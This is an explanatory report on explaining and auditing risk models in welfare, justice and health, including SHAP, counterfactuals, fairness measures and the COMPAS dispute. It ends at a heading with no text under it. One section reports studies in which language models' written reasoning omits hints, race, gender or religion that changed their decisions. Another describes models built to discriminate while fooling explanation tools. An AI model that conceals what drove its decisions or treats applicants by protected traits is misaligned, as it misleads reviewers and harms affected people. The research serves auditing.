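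Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the real model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) measures how close that copy is to the person, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The simple model g is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are the explanation. Whoever runs LIME has to decide how similar a copy must be to count as close, and that choice can change the weights.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. They were designed to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. In a risk model, the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of input i is:

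φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The result is the average change in the score when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose Ana applies for housing support at an office whose model uses only two facts: whether a payslip is missing and whether the claimant has recently changed address. The risk score is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with only a missing payslip, 0.20 with only a recent address change, and 0.60 with both. Both are true of Ana, so her score is 0.60.

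If the payslip comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 0.40. Its Shapley share is the average of these two increases, 0.30. The address change adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.50, the difference between Ana's score of 0.60 and the 0.10 she would get with neither fact.

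On their own, the two facts add 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises only when they occur together, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model shows that each fact contributes half.

Real models are harder to explain this way. Thirty inputs form more than a billion combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them. The method also requires treating inputs as absent, even one like age that everybody has. SHAP typically does this by filling in values from a background group of other people. Ana's shares could therefore change if the office compared her with claimants it had cleared rather than with all claimants, even if her data and the model stayed the same.

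### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to a person's data that would move the score across the threshold. If the office flags scores of 0.50 or more, Ana has two such explanations. She would have scored 0.20 with the payslip, or 0.30 without the address change. Either change would have prevented the flag, but the payslip is the only one she can still do anything about.

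Shapley shares do not show what Ana's score would be if she supplied the payslip. Subtracting the payslip's share from her score gives 0.30, but supplying the payslip would lower the score to 0.20. The next table adds a second invented model that gives Ana the same score and shares.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither fact | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk with missing payslip only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
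| Risk with recent address change only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Risk with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley share of missing payslip | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley share of address change | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the second model, the payslip would still clear Ana, with a score of 0.45, but staying at her old address would not, because she would score 0.55. A reviewer who saw only the shares could not tell the two models apart. The shares divide Ana's score among the facts about her. To learn what would have changed the outcome, the reviewer needs counterfactuals, which also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, staying at her old address alone would not clear Ana in the first model either, although the shares would be the same.

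An office can verify a counterfactual by entering the changed data and running the model again. A verified counterfactual is faithful, but it can be very incomplete. When several changes would each have cleared a claimant, whoever writes the letter chooses which to mention. An office could truthfully tell Ana about the payslip and leave out that Dutch citizenship would also have cleared her. Some changes are impossible, such as being older, and others cannot happen in isolation. If Ana moved closer to her childcare centre, her record would also show a recent change of address.

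### Attribution methods that disagree on the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

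The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measurements. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. If each method lists five inputs and three appear on both lists, agreement is 0.6. Other measures compare the order of the inputs and whether each raised or lowered the score. The explanations often disagreed across four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models. The researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

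Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. LIME approximates the model for cases similar to one person's, while SHAP compares that person with a background group. But a reviewer's screen might show either result under a heading like "main reasons for this score". The supplier's choice of method would then influence which facts the reviewer checks, probably without the reviewer knowing there was a choice.

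*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would remove the confusion caused by conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can miss the same things.

### What attributions cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear method, including SHAP, can fail at a task people commonly use it for. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score in the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

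Suppose an official uses the shares to predict how the model would respond if one input changed, such as whether Ana's score would rise or fall if she lived slightly further away. The theorem shows that the official's worst-case rates of correctly identifying a rise and correctly identifying a fall cannot add up to more than 1. A coin toss achieves the same total, with 0.5 for each.

In a model with one input, for example, completeness forces that input's share to equal Ana's score minus the average score. If her score equals the average, the share is zero, whether the curve is rising, falling or flat at her value. The full proof extends this idea. For almost any behaviour near a person's value, and any share one chooses, there is a model that produces both, because the shares depend partly on how the model treats people who are very different from that person.

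The theorem applies only to inputs that can take many values and to sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks. It does not cover yes-or-no inputs like Ana's payslip, although the two models in the table show a similar problem. For a purely linear model, the methods recover the behaviour exactly. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that most explanations in practice are wrong.

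Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They changed one input at a time to see how the networks behaved, then checked whether the attributions had revealed that behaviour. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only a small neighbourhood around an input did much better on some of the tabular data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would work.

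Their alternative is to query the model directly. To learn whether distance matters to Ana's score, an office can change only the distance and run the model again. In one of their worked cases, about 20,000 runs were enough to test ten inputs with no false alarms and detect more than 90% of real effects, provided the model's output could not change too abruptly. Querying a benefits model this way takes little compute and would produce the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

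### Models built to hide their use of race or sex

A developer can also deliberately make an after-the-fact explanation misleading. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this difference by building a model that discriminates against real people but gives unbiased results on the artificial cases.

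One of their datasets covered 6,172 defendants in Florida and came from an investigation of COMPAS, the proprietary risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*. They built a model that classified defendants by race alone, then made one version disguised from LIME and another disguised from SHAP. LIME ranked an irrelevant, made-up input first for every defendant in the test set. The disguise worked less well on SHAP, but in 84% of cases SHAP no longer ranked race first. The version disguised from LIME classified every real defendant as the original model had, and the version disguised from SHAP matched the original in 91% of cases.

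The evidence here does not show that any public supplier has done this. The experiment matters for procurement because it shows that explanations that don't mention race cannot prove that a model ignores it. An auditor who had counted the model's outputs by race would have found the discrimination immediately. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack, but counting outputs by race does not depend on any explanation method.

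Explanations can also mislead by accident. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an explanation suggested that a criminal justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. The paper also describes a test of methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Researchers scrambled what a model had learned, which should have changed the explanations completely, but some methods produced much the same pictures as before.

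### Written rationales from language models

A language model can explain its recommendation in ordinary sentences. It may write a short justification after its answer, or work through the problem in writing first, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Many recent models generate long written reasoning, separate from the answer that the user sees. These explanations are easy to read, but the model generates them in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they mention what determined the answer.

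Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model chooses that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. A 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic found that reasoning models frequently left the hint out. Later papers summarise its results differently. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives rates of mention as low as 25% for some hints, while *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts them below 20%.

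Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and analysed 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the working text in 55.4% of these responses, in both the working text and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The working-text-only share ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Reviewers who are shown only the final answer could therefore miss much of what the working text would reveal.

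These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear in a long text for other reasons, and because some of the wrong answers may have been mistakes that the hint did not cause. Young also reports that the choice of classifier alone can change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reverses the test by altering the model's written reasoning. The researchers inserted an instruction to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of the answer, with a reason that was either mild or plainly malicious. As the title indicates, the inserted text influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

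In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on hiring decisions, using real résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. They instructed the models not to discriminate and added realistic details about the employer. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

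In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. One language model suggested characteristics that might influence decisions, and software produced pairs of applications that differed in one of them. The researchers counted a characteristic as a hidden bias if it changed decisions in a consistent direction and the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found hidden biases involving gender, ethnicity, religion and writing style, among others.

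In one example, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions of the application, but the model called the debt an insurmountable problem in one and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

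Most of the gender and ethnicity effects favoured women and minorities, which is still different treatment based on a protected characteristic. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and some of the altered applications may also have differed in unintended ways. To check the method, the researchers planted known biases in a model. The method found 85% of the biases the model was instructed to conceal and correctly excluded all those it stated openly.

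Some researchers dispute what such results mean. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, because a text of limited length leaves things out. When the reasoning was sampled repeatedly, the chance that at least one version mentioned the professor rose sharply, though it barely rose for some other hints. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation. But an explanation that left out religion would still be inadequate for an applicant whose religion affected the decision, because that is the factor it most needed to include.

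*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it. That might be true of calculating a benefit through a dozen dependent steps, but probably not of judging whether a file looks suspicious. Karvonen and Marks make the same point about résumés, for which a model can easily produce a plausible justification afterwards. The models in these tests date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. An office can check whether they do by changing only a claimant's name or nationality in a sample of its own files and comparing the recommendations.

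### The case for using only interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that offices should avoid the problem by choosing models that people can read. A "black box" is a model that people cannot read, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

She mainly argues that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matched in 90% of cases, it would be wrong in the other 10%, and a reviewer could not tell which. An explanation can also omit too much to be useful. Afroogh and colleagues recount her example of a method that, given an image of a dog, produced almost the same picture to explain the labels "husky" and "flute".

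Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that for data with meaningful inputs, such as age and number of past offences, many models usually perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in the Florida data about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

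One reply is that simpler models are sometimes less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often outperform simpler ones. The difference is clearest with images, speech and free text. A points table cannot use a medical report or a tenant's letter unless somebody reduces the document to a few inputs, and that step may lose the decisive fact or require another opaque model.

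With tabular data, the loss is often smaller, and whether it matters depends on the threshold. If the four kinds of claimant in Ana's housing example were equally common, the best points table without a term for the combination would give scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55, each wrong by 0.05. These errors would change no decisions at a threshold of 0.50, but at one third the office would wrongly flag everyone with a missing payslip and no address change. An explainable boosting machine could remove the error with a single pair term, so an office should try one before concluding it needs a black box.

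A second reply is that a readable model can be wrong for reasons that are not visible in it. DUO's points table was about as readable as a model can be, yet the discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years. A curve does not show whether the labels behind it came from uneven investigations or measured the wrong thing. Slack and colleagues cite earlier legal and technical research showing that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because the inputs are correlated.

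This does not refute Rudin, who was comparing readable models with explained black boxes. A black box trained on the same labels would have the same defect. Readability makes some problems much easier to challenge. Anyone who reads her three rules can see that one of them uses sex, and a court could rule on that without an expert. For the tabular scores in most welfare, bail and fraud systems, her milder proposal seems right: the office should have to show what it gains from a model that nobody can read. Whichever model it chooses, the office needs to check the labels and the outcomes by group.

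### Proposals to replace explanation with verification

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with about fifty authors, attacks after-the-fact explanation more broadly. Afroogh and colleagues concentrate on neural networks and language models, and on explanations meant to give users justified trust. They accept that the same tools can help developers find faults. They argue that the field depends on five false assumptions:

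- Explaining the algorithm is always necessary or helpful for trust.
- AI systems reason in much the way that people do.
- Knowledge comes mainly from computation on data. The paper stresses communication and criticism among people.
- A system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts.
- Explanations lead people to trust a system to the right degree. Experiments with reviewers test this assumption directly.

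They add a logical argument that extends Rudin's. If the explanation is complete and faithful, the original model was never a black box. If it is not, people need a further explanation of how it relates to the original, and so on without end. This seems too strong. A street map is incomplete, but it can still correctly show the shortest route. Similarly, rerunning Ana's claim with the payslip included correctly answers one question about the model without further explanation.

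The paper proposes four lines of work in place of explanation. Under "interactive AI", field experts would help develop the system, test its outputs against known results, certify it and keep records for audit. "AI epistemology" would establish when a system's output counts as evidence. "User-sensible AI" would adapt communication to different groups, often through a professional they already trust. "Model-centered interpretability" would continue to study how models work internally, mainly for developers, without presenting the results as reasons for decisions. The paper compares this approach with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribe because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

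The comparison is persuasive for accuracy, because an office learns more about whether its flags are correct by checking a random sample than by reading attributions. But a drug trial measures whether patients recover, while a fraud model may be tested on the same skewed labels it learned from, so certification could confirm the bias. Ana also cannot choose a different benefits office, as a patient can refuse a drug. She is legally entitled to reasons in her own case, and a certificate that the system is usually right would not show her which document is missing.

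## Measuring bias, and why the measures conflict

An auditor can compare a model's outputs between groups without explaining any individual score, but first has to decide what to compare. Researchers have defined dozens of fairness measures. Five matter most for a flag like the one on Ana's claim, and each corresponds to a complaint that an affected person could reasonably make.

### Five measures and the complaints they capture

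| Measure | What must be equal between groups | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of the whole group that the system flags | "The office investigates people like us more often." |
| Equal false positive rates | The share of people with correct claims whom the system flags | "I did nothing wrong, and my group made me likelier to come under suspicion." |
| Equal false discovery rates | The share of flagged people who did nothing wrong | "The office flags us on weaker grounds." |
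| Equal false positive shares | The share of the whole group that the system wrongly flags | "Our community bears more of the system's mistakes." |
| Calibration | The real risk behind a given score | "A score of 0.8 means less for me than for other people." |

Statistical parity does not measure whether the flags are correct. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the four-fifths rule, a rough version of statistical parity in American employment law. Under this rule, if employers select members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group, that is evidence of adverse impact.

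Equal false discovery rates mean equal precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Researchers often call this predictive parity. The false positive share can be misleading, since it can be low in a group with many wrong claims simply because the group has few correct claims to flag by mistake.

None of the five measures counts the cases that a system misses. Missed cases matter most when a flag brings help, such as extra tutoring, because the people missed don't receive it. The relevant measure in such cases is the true positive rate. In a benefits office, this is the share of wrong claims that the system flags.

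### How different base rates force error rates apart

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation ties these rates together. Take a group of N claimants with base rate p. It contains pN wrong claims, and the system flags TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If the precision is PPV, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. At a precision of 0.6, for example, there are two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of mistaken flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with correct claims gives the false positive rate:

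FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from counts of people alone, so it applies to any way of flagging them, including an official's hunches. In the invented office below, precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
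|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Wrong claims flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 600 (26.7%) |
| False positive share | 8% | 16% |
| Share of group flagged | 20% | 40% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest member of group B is almost three times as likely to be flagged as an honest member of group A. Despite this equal precision, the system is not calibrated, because 10% of the claims it does not flag are wrong in group A, compared with 26.7% in group B.

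Suppose the office also requires a false positive rate of 10% in group B. If it keeps precision at 60%, it can flag only 60 honest people and 90 wrong claims, so it catches 90 of the 400 wrong claims instead of 240. To keep catching 240, the office would need to raise precision in group B to 80%. That would take a better model for group B, and a flag would then be more reliable there than in group A.

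### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS, the risk score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether each person was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores range from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 or more as higher risk. All the figures below are calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

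| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias. It argued that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races, as the false discovery rates indicate. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2016) found that the scores were also close to calibrated. Among defendants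 who scored 7, for instance, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

Each side was right on its own measure. ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. A judge wants to know what a score means, which depends on calibration, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly classed as someone who will, which is the false positive rate.

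The equation shows where the gap came from. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a ratio between two groups to compare each factor separately. In the Broward counts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times that for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6, and the higher true positive rate for Black defendants (72% against 52%) contributes a factor of 1.4. Their slightly higher precision reduces the ratio by about 15%.

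*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in the data. Among people scored too recently for a two-year follow-up, ProPublica had kept those with a new arrest and dropped those without one. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But precision depends on the base rate, so higher-risk scores were probably wrong more often than either side believed.

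Chouldechova also tried changing how the scores were interpreted so that the errors fell equally on both races. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that precision stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the predictions were no longer equally reliable for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that deliberately giving equally risky people different scores because of their race violates equal treatment. They suggest changing the consequences of a score instead, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that a false positive would no longer put anyone in jail.

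### The impossibility theorem and its limits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores, which needs no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who did nothing wrong have the same average score in each group.
- People for whom the predicted thing is true have the same average score in each group.

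A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof uses the fact that, in a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of wrong claims in it. Let x be the average score of people with correct claims and y the average score of people with wrong ones. For group A in the example above, 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. For group B, 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

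Statistical parity conflicts with the other measures too. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, a system can have both equal flagging rates and equal error rates only if it selects people at random. Random selection meets both conditions because it flags honest and dishonest claimants equally often.

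The theorem rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but it does not show that improving one measure always worsens the others. If the office in the example raised both precision and the true positive rate from 0.6 to 0.8, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 13.3%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 16.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and flags would remain equally reliable in both groups.

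Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this into a general equation for yes-or-no outcomes:

gap in scores among correct claims + gap in scores among wrong claims + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of wrong claims − its share of correct claims)

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. The terms on the left are weighted by how many people they concern and how mixed the groups are. Group B in the example files 67% of the wrong claims and 43% of the correct ones, so the last factor is 0.24. An office cannot change that factor by adjusting its model, but it can reduce the mean squared error. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another, and a fix that lowers accuracy increases the total. On the COMPAS data, methods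 that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase both another kind and the total.

The equation assumes that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. It also adds positive and negative gaps together, so they can cancel out, and a small total does not guarantee that every gap is small.

Small remaining differences may also be acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When each measure could differ by up to 5 percentage points between the groups, many combinations were possible as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched five real datasets for such combinations. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found them however many people were flagged.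 In data on a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, they found none.

This makes the theorem look less restrictive, but an office should not rely on it too heavily. Bell and colleagues used software that already knew the outcomes to choose whom to flag, so they showed that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them from the inputs. A tolerance of 5 points would also accept false positive rates of 2% and 7%, although honest people in the second group would be more than three times as likely to be flagged. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of models and improved several measures at once with little loss of performance.

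Someone still has to choose which measure takes priority, and the choice depends on what a flag does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, and says equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that leads to a second look. A benefits flag is like a screening test in that a reviewer opens the file before the agency acts, but it is closer to detention if the reviewer tends to accept the flag or the check delays the rent money.

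### Labels that record past enforcement

All the measures except statistical parity require knowing who did something wrong, but official records usually show only whom the authorities caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the Broward defendants counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people for the same behaviour.

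Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each file 200 wrong claims, but investigators find 80 in the first group and 160 in the second because they check the second more closely. The recorded base rates are 8% and 16%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. A model that fits these records perfectly will give the second group an average score twice as high, and an auditor who tests calibration against the same records will find nothing wrong. A test of statistical parity, which compares how often the model flags each group, would reveal the gap but could not show whether it came from behaviour or enforcement.

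Adjusting the data to make groups look alike can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data to equalise base rates. The standard measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a gap of about 10%. Such checks are rare for courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of judicial risk scores, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that validation studies often pay too little attention to how outcomes came to be recorded, and that very few report calibration.

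### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whose outcome becomes known. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Similarly, a bank that rejects an application as suspicious never learns how the applicant would have used the account.

People whose outcomes are observed can differ from those whose outcomes are not, even at the same score. If two defendants both score 7, a judge may detain the more worrying one because of facts the score leaves out. The released defendants will then be safer than their score suggests. If judges are stricter with one group, its released members will look especially safe, and the score will appear to overstate that group's risk when the difference is partly due to the judges' decisions.

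A benefits office has the problem in reverse, because it investigates the people it flags and often approves everyone else. In the two-group example, it would find 80 mistaken flags out of 200 in group A and 160 out of 400 in group B. It could calculate the false discovery rates, find them equal and report that the system was fair. It could not calculate the false positive rates, because it would not know how many of the unflagged people were honest. If it assumed that every unflagged claim was correct, it would get rates of 9% and 21%, which understates the real gap.

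An office can calculate the false positive share from just the number of mistaken flags and the size of the group, which makes the measure practical for welfare fraud models such as Amsterdam's. To learn the other rates, the office has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, which takes staff time and puts some honest people through a check.

### Unrecorded characteristics and small groups

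The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data does not help an office that never recorded ethnic origin. Aggregated figures like those in the DUO audit can show how often a system flags each group, but showing how often it does so wrongly requires somebody to link the groups to outcomes. Recorded data can also be unreliable. ProPublica used the racial categories that the sheriff's office had assigned, and matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

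Bias estimates for small groups are uncertain. ProPublica estimated how race affected the odds of a medium or high score, after accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Black defendants had 1.6 times the odds of white defendants, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 1.8. Native American defendants, a small group in the data, had four times the odds, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 18, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

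Even a large dataset may contain too few cases to measure a small group's true positive rate precisely. Pombal and colleagues used more than 500,000 bank account applications, of which about 1% were fraudulent. A group that made up 1% of those applicants would include only about 50 fraud cases. Intersections, such as women of one ethnic origin, are smaller still. Bell and colleagues show that base rates differ at least as much between such subgroups as between the larger groups they belong to, so equal treatment on several measures is also harder to achieve. An auditor who checks sex and ethnicity separately can miss a problem that affects one combination of the two.

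### Deleting the protected characteristic

Other variables can act as proxies for race or ethnic origin in a model that uses neither, though public bodies often cite that omission in the model's defence. COMPAS did not use race, but Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, which raised the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list postcode and age as proxies. Age is one because Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. In the Dutch childcare model, the time since a person's registration was a similar proxy.

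An office could also delete the proxies, but few useful inputs would remain. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, when groups have different base rates, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. Deleting only some of this information can lower accuracy and still leave much of the bias.

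Leaving a characteristic out of a risk score can create bias. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate their risk. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge there who treated a woman's score like a man's would have overestimated her risk, and could have learned this only from records that included defendants' sex.

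## Methods of reducing bias, and comparisons of how well they work

An office that finds a gap between groups can change five things: the outcome the model predicts, the data it learns from, its training objective, the threshold for flagging a case, or which finished model the office uses. Methods also differ in when they need information about a person's group, which matters because the law restricts the use of that information.

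| Where the method acts | Example | When it needs each person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Target and labels | Predicting illness instead of medical costs | Only to check the result |
| Training data | Reweighing past cases | While preparing the data |
| Training objective | A limit on the gap in missed cases | During training |
| Threshold | A separate threshold for each group | At every decision |
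| Choice of model | A search among equally accurate models | While comparing candidates |

### Changing what the model predicts

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The score did not use race, and the hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

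The gap came from the model's target, which was each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who tested calibration against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from barriers to care, such as transport, and from distrust or bias in dealings with doctors.

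To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year ahead, which would not be available to a model in advance, so these figures do not show the result of predicting need instead of cost. They are often presented that way, for example in Ragnedda and Ruiu's *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (2026). When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the top group was 14.1% for a model that predicted costs and nearly double that, 26.7%, for one that predicted active chronic conditions.

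Whether the change made the model less accurate depends on the measure. The top group chosen by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs and 14.8% of active chronic conditions. The top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of costs and 10.5% of conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Using a target that combined health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

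Doctors also helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from random enrolment among patients with similar scores and the 26.9% expected from choosing those with the worst predicted health. A feature attribution would probably not have helped the doctors much, because the bias came from the target the algorithm was trained to predict, not from any single input.

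### Reweighing the training data

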